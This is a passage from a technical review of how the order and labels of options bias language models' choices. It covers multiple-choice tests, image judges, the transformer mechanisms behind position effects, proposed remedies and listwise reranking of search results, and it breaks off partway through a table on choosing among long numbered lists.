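Reversing the labels also lowered a small model's score on easy questions. On questions about dog breeds where the wrong descriptions came from unrelated subjects, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 100% with the usual labels but 73.2% with reversed ones, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100% with both. The small model's perfect score shows that it could recognise the right description, so it must have had trouble giving the letter. It may, for example, have found the right description in first place and written "A" although the label there was D. If so, the letter in a reply can reflect an option's position rather than its label, and an experimenter who only counts letters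 would mistake an effect of position for an effect of the label.

Labels without a natural order avoid most of this difficulty. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, used them to test Qwen3-VL-4B as an image judge, which picks the generated image that best fits a request. The test had 300 requests about life in ten countries, with three or four images each, and the judge saw every set of images in three orders. If position had no influence, it would have chosen the first image 27.8% of the time, given the mix of three-image and four-image sets.

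With the labels A to D, the judge chose the first image in 48.8% of cases. One request was for a Chilean family lunch with children finishing a corn pie. In each of the three orders, the judge chose the first image, so the average human rating of its choice was 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on the order.

Seo then replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the images' order. The judge now chose the first image 51.8% of the time, slightly more often than before. A preference for A or for other labels that start a series cannot explain this result, because the first image no longer had such a label. The reply format was not responsible either, because the judge still picked the first image 44.8% of the time when it only had to name its choice instead of ranking all the images as usual.

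This is the clearest evidence of position bias without letters in a recent model, but it comes from one small model that did only slightly better than random choice. The images it returned had an average rating of 0.77, against 0.73 for images chosen at random. Seo also added the test with codes after seeing the main results. The codes were still labels, which the judge had to copy into its reply, so the prompt was not equivalent to a plain list of search results.

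The larger Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image 27.3% of the time, almost exactly the expected rate, but its choice changed with the order for 43% of the requests. It therefore showed *order sensitivity* without position bias, meaning that reordering the images changed its answers but did not consistently favour any one position. Counting how often the model chose each position would not reveal this sensitivity.

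### What happens without any labels

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed the labels and measured order sensitivity directly. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, 191 questions about images and put the text options in every possible order, which meant two orders for some questions and 24 for others. The last column below gives the share of questions for which the model chose the same option text every time:

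| Labels in the prompt | How the answer was read | Average accuracy | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Most probable letter | 40.3% | 17.3% |
| Letters | Most probable option text | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| None | Most probable option text | 46.6% | 61.3% |

The model became much more consistent. About two-thirds of the improvement came from scoring option texts instead of letters, and the rest came from removing the letters from the prompt. This agrees with Nowak and colleagues' results on nonsense questions, where the form of the reply also mattered more than the labels in the prompt. The model did not lose accuracy as it became more consistent, unlike many of the open models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023.

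Even without labels, reordering the options changed the model's answer to nearly 39% of the questions. The model was often close to guessing, which gives order more influence. It scored 46.6%, while random choices would have scored about 36% on this mixture of two-option and four-option questions. Cheng and colleagues found the same general pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, both from 2025, but these are also small models.

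One of their examples shows why order sensitivity is broader than position bias. LLaVA was asked which cartoon character was on a clock. The correct answer, Mickey Mouse, was always the second option, and only the three wrong answers changed places. LLaVA still switched from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny, both with and without labels. The answer-moving test would not reveal this kind of error.

Nowak and colleagues also tried dashes and full-text answers on ordinary benchmarks with their 13 open models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters. They moved the correct answer through all the positions and measured the variance in accuracy (the square of the standard deviation) with the old format and the new one. On average, the new format cut the variance to a third of its former value, so a standard deviation of 10 points would fall to about 6.

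The size of the improvement depended on the benchmark. These are the averages across the 13 models, where 1 means no change:

| Benchmark | Options per question | Variance with dashes and full answers, relative to letters |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE, in four European languages | 4 | 0.23 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.33 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 4 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.99 |

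There was no improvement on average on MMLU-Pro, which has the longest lists of options. The variance fell for seven models and rose for six, almost quadrupling for gpt-oss-20b. The lack of improvement on long lists matters for search results, which often come in lists of about ten. But MMLU-Pro's questions also differ from those in the other benchmarks, so the number of options may not be the cause.

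Nowak and colleagues changed the labels and the form of the reply together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop in variance came from each change. On every benchmark except GPQA, they also moved the correct answers in the worked examples along with the correct answer to the test question. Some of the variance with letters may therefore have come from models copying the examples. GPQA is the fairest comparison because its examples stayed the same. Its variance still fell by half on average, though it rose for four of the 13 models.

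### Writing a question is different from answering one

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai had ten models write multiple-choice questions. They estimated that removing the letters from the options raised the odds of a model putting the correct answer first by 76%. The average share of questions with the correct answer first rose from 27.9% to 39.4%. The share rose for nine of the ten models, most sharply for DeepSeek-Reasoner, from 28.5% to 55.2%.

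Models generally put the correct answer first more often without letters, but this did not always make the distribution less even. Gemini 3 Pro put it first in only 13.4% of its questions with letters and 23.9% without, which is closer to the even share of 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, putting it first about 11% of the time in both cases. Without letters, it put the correct answer third almost half the time.

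These results give little direct evidence about how a model reads a list, because the model was writing the options one after another, not selecting from options already in the prompt. Its "preference for the first place" is therefore a tendency to write the correct answer before the wrong ones. This order is natural because someone who has just written a question already has the answer in mind but still has to invent the alternatives. Labelling the options with letters may disrupt this tendency by making the output look more like a published exam, where the correct answer can have any letter.

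Still, the shift may not be limited to writing, because it resembles the one in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' survey experiment, where models chose among existing options.

### Model size and ways of prompting

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, by Yining Li, Huayang Li and colleagues, compares eight models with between 1.7 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. They ran the answer-moving test on about 14,000 English questions from MMLU. A model either answered directly or first received the instruction to think step by step, and in each case it saw either no worked examples or five. These are the position gaps, in percentage points:

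| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
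| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues concluded that larger models have less bias. The smallest model was more biased than the rest, but the trend among the others is weak. When the models answered directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. Total size can also be misleading. With five examples, Qwen3-30B had a much larger gap than Qwen3-32B, possibly because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters.

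Other experiments also give mixed results on whether larger models are less biased. Seo's 8-billion-parameter judge had almost none of the position bias of the 4-billion-parameter one, but in the question-writing experiment, several larger models distributed correct answers less evenly than the smaller ones. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, leading models gave a right answer in one order and a wrong one in the other on 0.5 to 6.2% of the questions, compared with 25 to 30% for small models. The small models' answers seem to have been unstable rather than biased towards a position or letter. They changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and the models used the five answer letters about equally often. The first result alone would not rule out a position bias, because the shuffle spread the correct answers over all the positions.

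Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect than model size. When prompts included no worked examples, it reduced the gap for six of the eight models, often by more than half. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. The reductions are a substantial change from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that such reasoning hardly helped gpt-3.5-turbo. *GYROval* correctly says that step-by-step prompting doesn't eliminate the bias, but it understates how much the method now helps many models on English questions.

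Worked examples could make the bias much worse when the models answered directly. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The accuracy gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples introduced bias, for instance because some letters were correct more often than others.

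Not every model copies such a pattern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini saw three worked examples that favoured option B before they answered medical questions. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2% of the time. Gemini's accuracy changed in the opposite direction from the one the examples encouraged, falling by 7 points when B was correct and rising by 10 when B was wrong.

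GPT-5.2 is the main exception among the large models in the MMLU results. Li and colleagues present it as one of the more robust models, but with step-by-step reasoning and five examples it had the largest gap of all eight, 8.1 points. This combination more than doubled its gap, while nearly removing the bias of several other models.

### Results in other languages

The gaps were often larger outside English. Li and colleagues repeated the test in four other languages with 1,425 questions in each, asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving no examples:

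| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
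| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Chance alone can produce a gap of about two points with this many questions, so DeepSeek-V4 shows little sign of bias in any language. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is far too large to be due to chance. Its average gap over the four languages other than English was 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's.

Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in every other language. Testing it only in English would not have revealed this. A language's script or distance from English cannot explain the pattern, since Qwen3-235B had its smallest gap in Arabic. Anyone who uses a model in another language would have to test that model in that language.

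Li and colleagues call all of this position bias, but the labels always ran from "(A)" to "(D)", so the gaps in both tables could equally come from label bias.

They also report that accuracy in the multiple-choice tests was generally highest when the correct answer came first. In the Ukrainian exam, by contrast, most models avoided A. The two studies differ in their questions, languages and prompts, and most of all in whether the model was shown the question. This is another reason not to assume that a preference found in blind guesses will reappear when a model answers normally.

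### How far long reasoning helps

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position bias. In the multiple-choice tests, this claim depends on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Nearly all the evidence of an improvement comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy became more even across the four positions in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4 had almost nothing left to correct, because its English gap was only 1.5 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and its overall accuracy was lower in thinking mode.

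Reasoning may reduce these biases when the model can work out the answer. A model that has calculated the answer to a physics problem only has to find the matching option, so a slight preference for A is unlikely to change the result. Reasoning helps less when the options are equally good or the model lacks the information it needs.

In Ovcharov's blind test, for example, models had no question to reason about. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item and still chose D almost three times as often as A. Reasoning did not prevent lopsided results in question writing either. When the letters were removed, DeepSeek-Reasoner, a version of R1, had the largest increase in the share of correct answers placed first, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking's share rose from 29.3% to 42.2%.

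A choice among search results may or may not have a correct answer. If only one result contains the fact that the user wants, reasoning may lead the model to choose it wherever it appears in the list. If several results would do equally well, there is no correct answer to find, and the exam results give little reason to expect that order won't affect the model's choice.

### Which results agree with the 2023 finding

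LLaVA-v1.5-13B gives the most direct support for the 2023 finding, because its preference moved with the letter A and the number 1, but it is also a 2023 model. Among newer models, the best evidence that label bias still exists is that Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option depends partly on the labels. Nowak and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues got more consistent answers without letters. This is compatible with label bias, but it better supports the narrower claim that having to reply with a letter makes a model less reliable.

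Sonnet 4.6 consistently avoids the first option and the image judge prefers the first image, and neither result fits the 2023 finding. The image judge is the stronger counterexample because its codes had no order, while Sonnet's labels always did. The question-writing results also conflict with the idea that removing letters removes most of the bias, although they concern a different task. Li and colleagues' position gaps fit either explanation.

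The newer experiments therefore support only the second half of *GYROval*'s description of the bias as "token-level and model-specific". Models differ in which option they favour, how strongly they favour it and whether new labels make any difference. None of these experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026. The only ones that tested recent large models with different labels or no labels either used hidden questions or had the models write their own questions.

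## How labels and order affect the answer inside the model

The layout of a list can change a model's answer in two ways. In the *label route*, the model gives certain label tokens, such as A, extra probability when it writes its answer. In the *order route*, the model processes an item differently depending on what comes before it and how far it is from the answer. To trace either route, researchers have to inspect and change a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models.

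These models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens, and the *feed-forward* part then processes each vector separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to score every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities.

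### The preference for A in GPT-2

Li and Gao (*Anchored Answers*, 2024) traced how labels affect the answer inside GPT-2, a family of four OpenAI models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested the models on five sets of questions with two to five options, using only questions whose correct answer was not A. The models still often chose A. On difficult school science questions, the smallest model chose it 54.6% of the time and the second largest 97.6%. The preference also appeared when the questions consisted of random words or characters.

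The evidence from inside the models is more specific than these counts, which can't separate label bias from position bias. A feed-forward layer adds up thousands of stored vectors, called *value vectors*, in amounts that depend on the input. Li and Gao scored each important value vector against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, to see which tokens it made more likely. In every GPT-2 model, they found at least one value vector in the later layers that strongly favoured A over the correct letter.

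In the second-largest model, the tokens that one such vector promoted most included "A" and "An". In the smallest, one vector promoted "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", which all often begin sentences. This fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' explanation for the preference for A.

Attention contributed too. An attention layer has several *heads*, each of which separately weights the earlier tokens. Just before the smallest model answered one of the questions, two of its heads gave more weight to the letter A than to the correct letter, B.

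Li and Gao then edited the value vectors as follows, where u(A) is the vector that the model uses to score the token A:

new value vector = old value vector − u(A) + 8 × u(correct letter)

They applied the edit to questions that a model had wrongly answered with A. Accuracy rose to 100% in many cases, including for the smallest model on the difficult science questions. GPT-2 can't have known all those answers. The edit itself seems to have supplied the correct letter, so the scores show only that a single value vector can control which letter the model writes.

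Changing the attention heads was less effective, even though this edit also used the correct answer. In the second-smallest model, Li and Gao swapped one head's attention to A with its attention to the correct letter. Over 90% of the answers then became correct on a two-option task, but no more than 28% did on the other four tasks. They concluded that the feed-forward layers were the more important source of the bias.

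The study shows that a model can store a preference for a letter in its weights, but it provides little evidence of how common this is in current models. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and was not trained to follow instructions. Li and Gao did not test larger models and noted that the bias might be absent from them. Ovcharov's tests on the Ukrainian exam showed that many newer models avoid A, so they can't simply have inherited GPT-2's preference for A.

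### Evidence from larger models

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found signs of both a label preference and a position preference in Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Some of its feed-forward vectors favoured the token A before the model had received any question, and one attention head favoured the first option even after the researchers reordered the options. When the first option is labelled A, as it usually is, the two preferences reinforce each other.

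Labels that are words can also bias the model's answer, as letters do. When Llama-2-7B had to classify film reviews as "good" or "bad", its feed-forward vectors favoured "good", and the model chose that word more often. When the labels were "satisfied" and "disappointed", the model favoured "disappointed".

The location of the bias differs from model to model. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, gave Llama-3-8B the same questions with the options in different orders. They compared the model's internal vectors for correct and incorrect answers, and found the largest differences in the last layers. They then set 32 rows of the final scoring matrix to zero, which removed about 0.002% of the model's weights. Accuracy on the difficult science questions rose from 52.3% to 56.7%, and the answers became more evenly spread over the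 letters. The same edit had almost no effect on Mistral-7B. The experiment did not show whether the edit reduced label bias or position bias.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined when a model selects an option and when it selects a letter. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B from the models' internal vectors at different points in the prompt. They then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Right after the last option, the classifiers could predict the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could predict the letter but no longer the position.

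The models therefore seem to pick an option first and look up its letter afterwards. If so, position bias could affect the first step and label bias the second. This would help explain why answers in the experiments by Nowak and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues became more consistent when the model no longer had to reply with a letter. This link is only plausible, because Wong and colleagues measured neither bias. Changing the early signal also had almost no effect on the letter the model wrote, so the signal may be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

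### How order changes a list without labels

Two features of transformers make the order of a list matter. The first is *causal attention*, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The second is *positional encoding*, which represents each token's position and affects how strongly distant tokens interact.

Take a search for "largest planet" that returns three unlabelled results, about Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. To keep the numbers small, suppose that the query and each result are two tokens long. The query then occupies tokens 0 and 1, the results occupy tokens 2 to 7, and the answer begins at token 8. The table shows what changes when the Mars result moves from the start of the list to the end:

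| Result | Tokens, Mars first | Can take in | Tokens, Mars last | Can take in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2–3 | Query | 6–7 | Query, Jupiter, Saturn |
| Jupiter | 4–5 | Query, Mars | 2–3 | Query |
| Saturn | 6–7 | Query, Mars, Jupiter | 4–5 | Query, Jupiter |

When Mars comes first, the vectors for the Jupiter result can reflect a comparison with Mars, but when Mars comes last, the model processes Jupiter as if it were the only result. Moving Mars to the end also puts Jupiter's last token five tokens from the answer instead of three. The model can still compare all three results when it begins its answer, because the answer comes after the whole list, but the vectors it compares are different. These changes occur even if the results have no letters or numbers beside them.

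### Why early and late items can gain influence

Causal attention tends to favour early tokens, and the effect grows with each layer. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each one divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token takes in the first token both directly and through the second token, which is now half made up of the first. Its vector is then 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%.

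Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result. In a network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the tokens say. (The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within certain bounds.)

Positional encodings can pull in the opposite direction by weakening attention between distant tokens. In one simple scheme, the attention score falls by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that with t layers, the most influential token is then about

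t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back. With ten layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves it to 190, while doubling m moves it to 45. The most popular encoding, called RoPE, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on their position. According to Wu and colleagues, it also favours nearby tokens, but much less strongly.

Real models do not concentrate all their influence on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by including a step that the earlier proof left out. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so part of the original vector survives. In the three-token example, if each token keeps half of its vector in every layer, the mixture after two layers is 32% first token, 24% second and 44% third, so the middle token now has the least influence.

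Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten open models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B. They measured a token's influence by how much a small change to its vector altered the probability of the next word. Influence was often greatest at the two ends of a text and lowest in the middle. Their theory's predictions had to shift by an average of 9% of the text's length to match these measurements, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory.

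These measurements come from ordinary text, not lists of options. They also concern influence on the next word, not accuracy or choice. Herasimchyk and colleagues left the connection with performance on actual tasks to future work.

### Experiments that remove the effect of order

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that order can affect a transformer only through causal attention and positional encoding, because the other parts process each token the same way wherever it is. If so, changing both should remove the effect of order.

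Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, makes two changes to how a model processes a list of documents, without retraining the model. First, it lets every document take in information from every other document, while the words within a document keep their normal order. Second, it ignores the documents' places in the prompt when it assigns positions. When the model processes a document, PINE places that document last and orders the others by relevance, measured by the model's own attention, with the most relevant closest. Wang and colleagues proved that the output is then the same for every order of the documents.

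One test of PINE used a task in which a model picks the better of two replies. On reasoning questions, Llama-3-70B without PINE scored 87.8% when the better reply came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it scored 87.6% in both cases. PINE roughly doubled the running time on this task and increased running time about eightfold with 20 documents, which limits its use as a remedy.

Wang and colleagues also gave Llama 3 models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and blocked attention between the documents. Accuracy generally fell most when the answer was in an early document. This agrees with the theory that causal attention favours early items.

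For unlabelled lists, the most direct test comes from Cheng and colleagues. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 75 questions about images, each with four unlabelled options in all 24 possible orders. Inside the model, the order made no difference until the output of the first attention step. They then gave each option a fixed position for the encoding, or a fixed set of other options that it could take in, or both, regardless of the order in the prompt:

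| What stayed fixed | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Encoded positions | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Which options each one could take in | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Both | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Fixing only the encoded positions, or only the order in which the options could take in information, made the model less consistent than before, probably because the two then contradicted each other. Fixing both removed nearly all the order sensitivity, and two small models from 2025 gave similar results.

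In a further test, Cheng and colleagues gave all the options the same starting position and blocked attention between them. The model gave the same answer in every order for 93.3% of the questions, and for all of them when it calculated with more decimal places. The remaining differences came from rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a computer slightly different results. The sample is small, but it shows that order can affect the answer without labels.

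In *Positional Overload*, Kinder, Edman and colleagues (2025) used the same combination of shared positions and blocked attention on a much larger set of questions from MMLU. They replaced the letters with bullet points and had four models from 2023 and 2024 write out the chosen option. With normal processing, the models chose some positions significantly more often than others in all but one of the tests, but no significant preference remained with the combined method. Without further training, the method also reduced accuracy by up to 10%. They noted that position bias hardly affected the accuracy of the newer models and seemed to matter only when those models were unsure of the answer.

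### What the two routes predict

Removing the labels from the items can stop labels from affecting the answer, but only if the reply contains no labels either. The order of the items can still affect the answer with or without labels, because the items still come one after another.

An open order route does not guarantee a position bias, since Seo's larger image judge was sensitive to order without favouring any position.

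Nor do the mechanisms predict which position a model will favour. Causal attention favours early items, while positional encodings and the surviving part of each vector favour late ones, and the balance varies between models. On the task of picking the better reply, Qwen-1.5-4B scored 29.5% when the better reply came first and 76.6% when it came second. The much larger Qwen-1.5-110B leaned the other way, with 87.2% and 75.7%. (A preference for the letter A or B may have contributed.)

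Training also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks, especially those with more layers, still tended to favour early items. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with positional encodings did best at both ends of the list and worst in the middle. Kinder and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on questions whose first option was always correct, and the models then chose the first option almost every time. The same training had no such effect when the models used shared positions and blocked attention.

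An item can influence the answer in a way that makes the model less likely to choose it. For example, a model may take in a lot of information from the first search result and use it to reject that result. In long lists, the model does not always choose the items that receive the most attention.

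## Ranking items and choosing from long numbered lists

A search engine or recommender system can give a model dozens or hundreds of items. In most experiments on such lists, each item has a number or letter that the model uses in its reply. Reordering the items often changes the result. A few experiments also changed the labels separately, and most of these suggest that order matters more than the labels, although labels affected some models too.

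### How listwise reranking works

Many search systems work in two stages. First, a fast method such as BM25, which scores documents by the query words they contain, picks perhaps 100 candidates from a large collection. A language model then puts them in a better order. In listwise reranking, the model compares many candidates in one prompt instead of scoring each one separately.

In the numbered format of *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, the model replies with a ranking such as "2 > 3 > 1", and a program sorts the passages accordingly. The 2023 models could not handle 100 passages at once, so the prompt contained a window of 20, which moved from the end of the list to the start in steps of ten. With eight passages, a window of four and a step of two, the procedure works like this:

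1. The model ranks the passages in places 5 to 8.
2. The window moves to places 3 to 6, where the two best passages from the first window compete with two new ones.
3. The window moves to places 1 to 4, and the model ranks the last group.

The best passage can therefore rise from last place to first if the model ranks it in the top half of every window. Ranking 100 passages takes nine prompts.

These prompts label items with numbers that restart at 1 in every window, so each number always marks the same position, as in an ordinary exam question.

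Researchers usually score a ranking with nDCG@10, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. A relevant passage earns full credit in first place, 63% in second, 29% in tenth and none below that, and the total is divided by the highest possible total. On 43 search queries, gpt-3.5-turbo raised the score of BM25's ranking from 50.6 to 65.8. When it received the same passages in reverse order, it scored only 32.8, and in random order 25.2, both far below BM25 alone.

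Position bias can explain only part of this loss. A passage that starts in last place must do well in nine windows to reach the top, while one that starts in first place appears only in the final window. Mistakes by the model therefore hurt late passages more, even if it has no preference for any position. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found that many relevant passages became "trapped" near their starting places. A simple preference for early passages would also have made the reversed order score lowest, because it puts the most promising passages last, but the random order scored lower.

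Newer models can read the whole list at once, which removes the effect of the windows. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts all 100 candidates into one prompt, has the model name the best and the worst, then removes those two and repeats until all are ranked. Reversing the order of the candidates lowered nDCG@10 for all three open models tested, by as much as 13.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Repeated runs with the same order gave the same scores, so random variation can't explain the drop. *ResRank* (2026) reports the same pattern for a specially trained reranker, which did best with the original search order and worst with the reverse.

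### Preferences that change with the order

A lower score shows that order matters but not how the ranking changed. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave models the same items in 20 different orders and checked whether the rankings agreed. A model that prefers one film to another should do so wherever the two appear in the prompt.

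Suppose a model ranks the films *Heat*, *Jaws* and *Up* for the same user three times:

| Order in the prompt | Ranking by the model | Winner's place in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *Heat*, *Jaws*, *Up* | *Heat*, *Jaws*, *Up* | First |
| *Jaws*, *Up*, *Heat* | *Up*, *Heat*, *Jaws* | Second |
| *Up*, *Heat*, *Jaws* | *Jaws*, *Up*, *Heat* | Third |

Bito and colleagues measure consistency in three ways:

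- *Pairwise Preference Instability* (PPI) shows how much the preference between two items depends on where they are in the prompt. For each combination of places, it takes the share of runs in which the first item beats the second, then subtracts the lowest share from the highest. *Heat* always beats *Jaws* when they are in places 1 and 2, and always loses when they are in places 2 and 3, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. The other two pairs also give 1, the maximum. (With longer lists, Bito and colleagues group the places into regions such as the start, middle and end.)
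- *Global Preference Inconsistency* (GPI) shows how badly the preferences fit even the best single ranking. Here *Heat* beats *Jaws* in two of three runs, *Jaws* beats *Up* in two of three, and *Up* beats *Heat* in two of three, so the preferences go round in a circle. The ranking *Heat*, *Jaws*, *Up* contradicts one run for each of the first two pairs and two runs for the third. This gives (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.44, and no other ranking does better. A perfectly coherent model would have a GPI of 0, and the maximum is 0.5.
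- *Listwise Output Consistency* (LOC) compares whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Any two of the three rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, so LOC is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. Identical rankings would score 1.

The example also shows that exposure can be equal even when the order of the items determines the winner. *Exposure* is how often the item in a given place in the prompt reaches the top of the ranking. Here each place produces the winner once, so a test that only counted winners by position would find no bias. Seo's larger image judge also showed order sensitivity without position bias.

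Bito and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on lists of 25 films or books. LOC was between 0.58 and 0.70, so two rankings of the same items disagreed on 15 to 21% of pairs, or roughly 45 to 63 of the 300 in a list.

They also tried three methods of reducing the effect of order. Bootstrapping combines the rankings from three random orders. SGS has the model pick one item, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats. STELLA first measures how a model's choices depend on position, then uses this pattern to correct the results of up to ten further prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on films, where the hit rate is a measure of how well the top five match the user's later choices:

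| Method | Hit rate | PPI | GPI | LOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no correction | 0.556 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| SGS | 0.563 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| STELLA | 0.592 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

STELLA made exposure more equal and had the highest hit rate, but its rankings were by far the least consistent. It also had the highest hit rate and the least consistent rankings with the other two models and with books. Its rankings are probably inconsistent because it learns only from the first item in each prompt, so it has little information about the lower places. LOC gives a disagreement about places 20 and 21 the same weight as one about places 1 and 2, so it may overstate how much the inconsistency matters to a user who looks only at the top few results.

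PPI is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute value. With three regions, each pair of items has nine possible combinations but only 20 runs, or about two per combination. A pair that the model ranks almost equally could therefore easily have a PPI near 1, even if its order varied for reasons unrelated to position.

Other recent methods include fine-tuning the model, as in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026). *Learning from Emptiness* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the preferences the model has when the passages are blank, and *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) changes how the model processes the list.

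### How consistency falls as lists grow

An earlier study by the same team, *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025), tested the effect of list length. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, ranked a list and then the same list in reverse. The table shows the agreement between the two rankings, again as Kendall's tau. The model either ranked all the items at once or picked them one at a time:

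| Items in the list | Films, all at once | Films, one at a time | Books, all at once | Books, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The two rankings agreed on about 84% of pairs with ten films but only 74% with 30. Some of this disagreement came from randomness in the model's replies, because repeated rankings of ten films in the same order had an average tau of 0.90. Shuffling the films between runs lowered the average to about 0.70, so order also had a substantial effect.

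Picking one item at a time nearly stopped the decline, so the longer list was only part of the problem. Having to write out a complete ranking in one reply probably added to it. But greater consistency did not always mean better recommendations. With 30 books, the model's top five included 44% of the user's favourites when it picked one book at a time and 53% when it ranked them all at once.

### Choosing one item out of 160

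In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), the model had to choose a single correct item from 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 numbered candidates and reply with its number. The tasks included finding the right passage for a question that takes several steps to answer (HotpotQA), choosing a medical diagnosis (MIMIC) and classifying scientific papers. Accuracy fell on every task as the lists grew:

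| Model | Task | 5 candidates | 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 88.0% | 28.7% |
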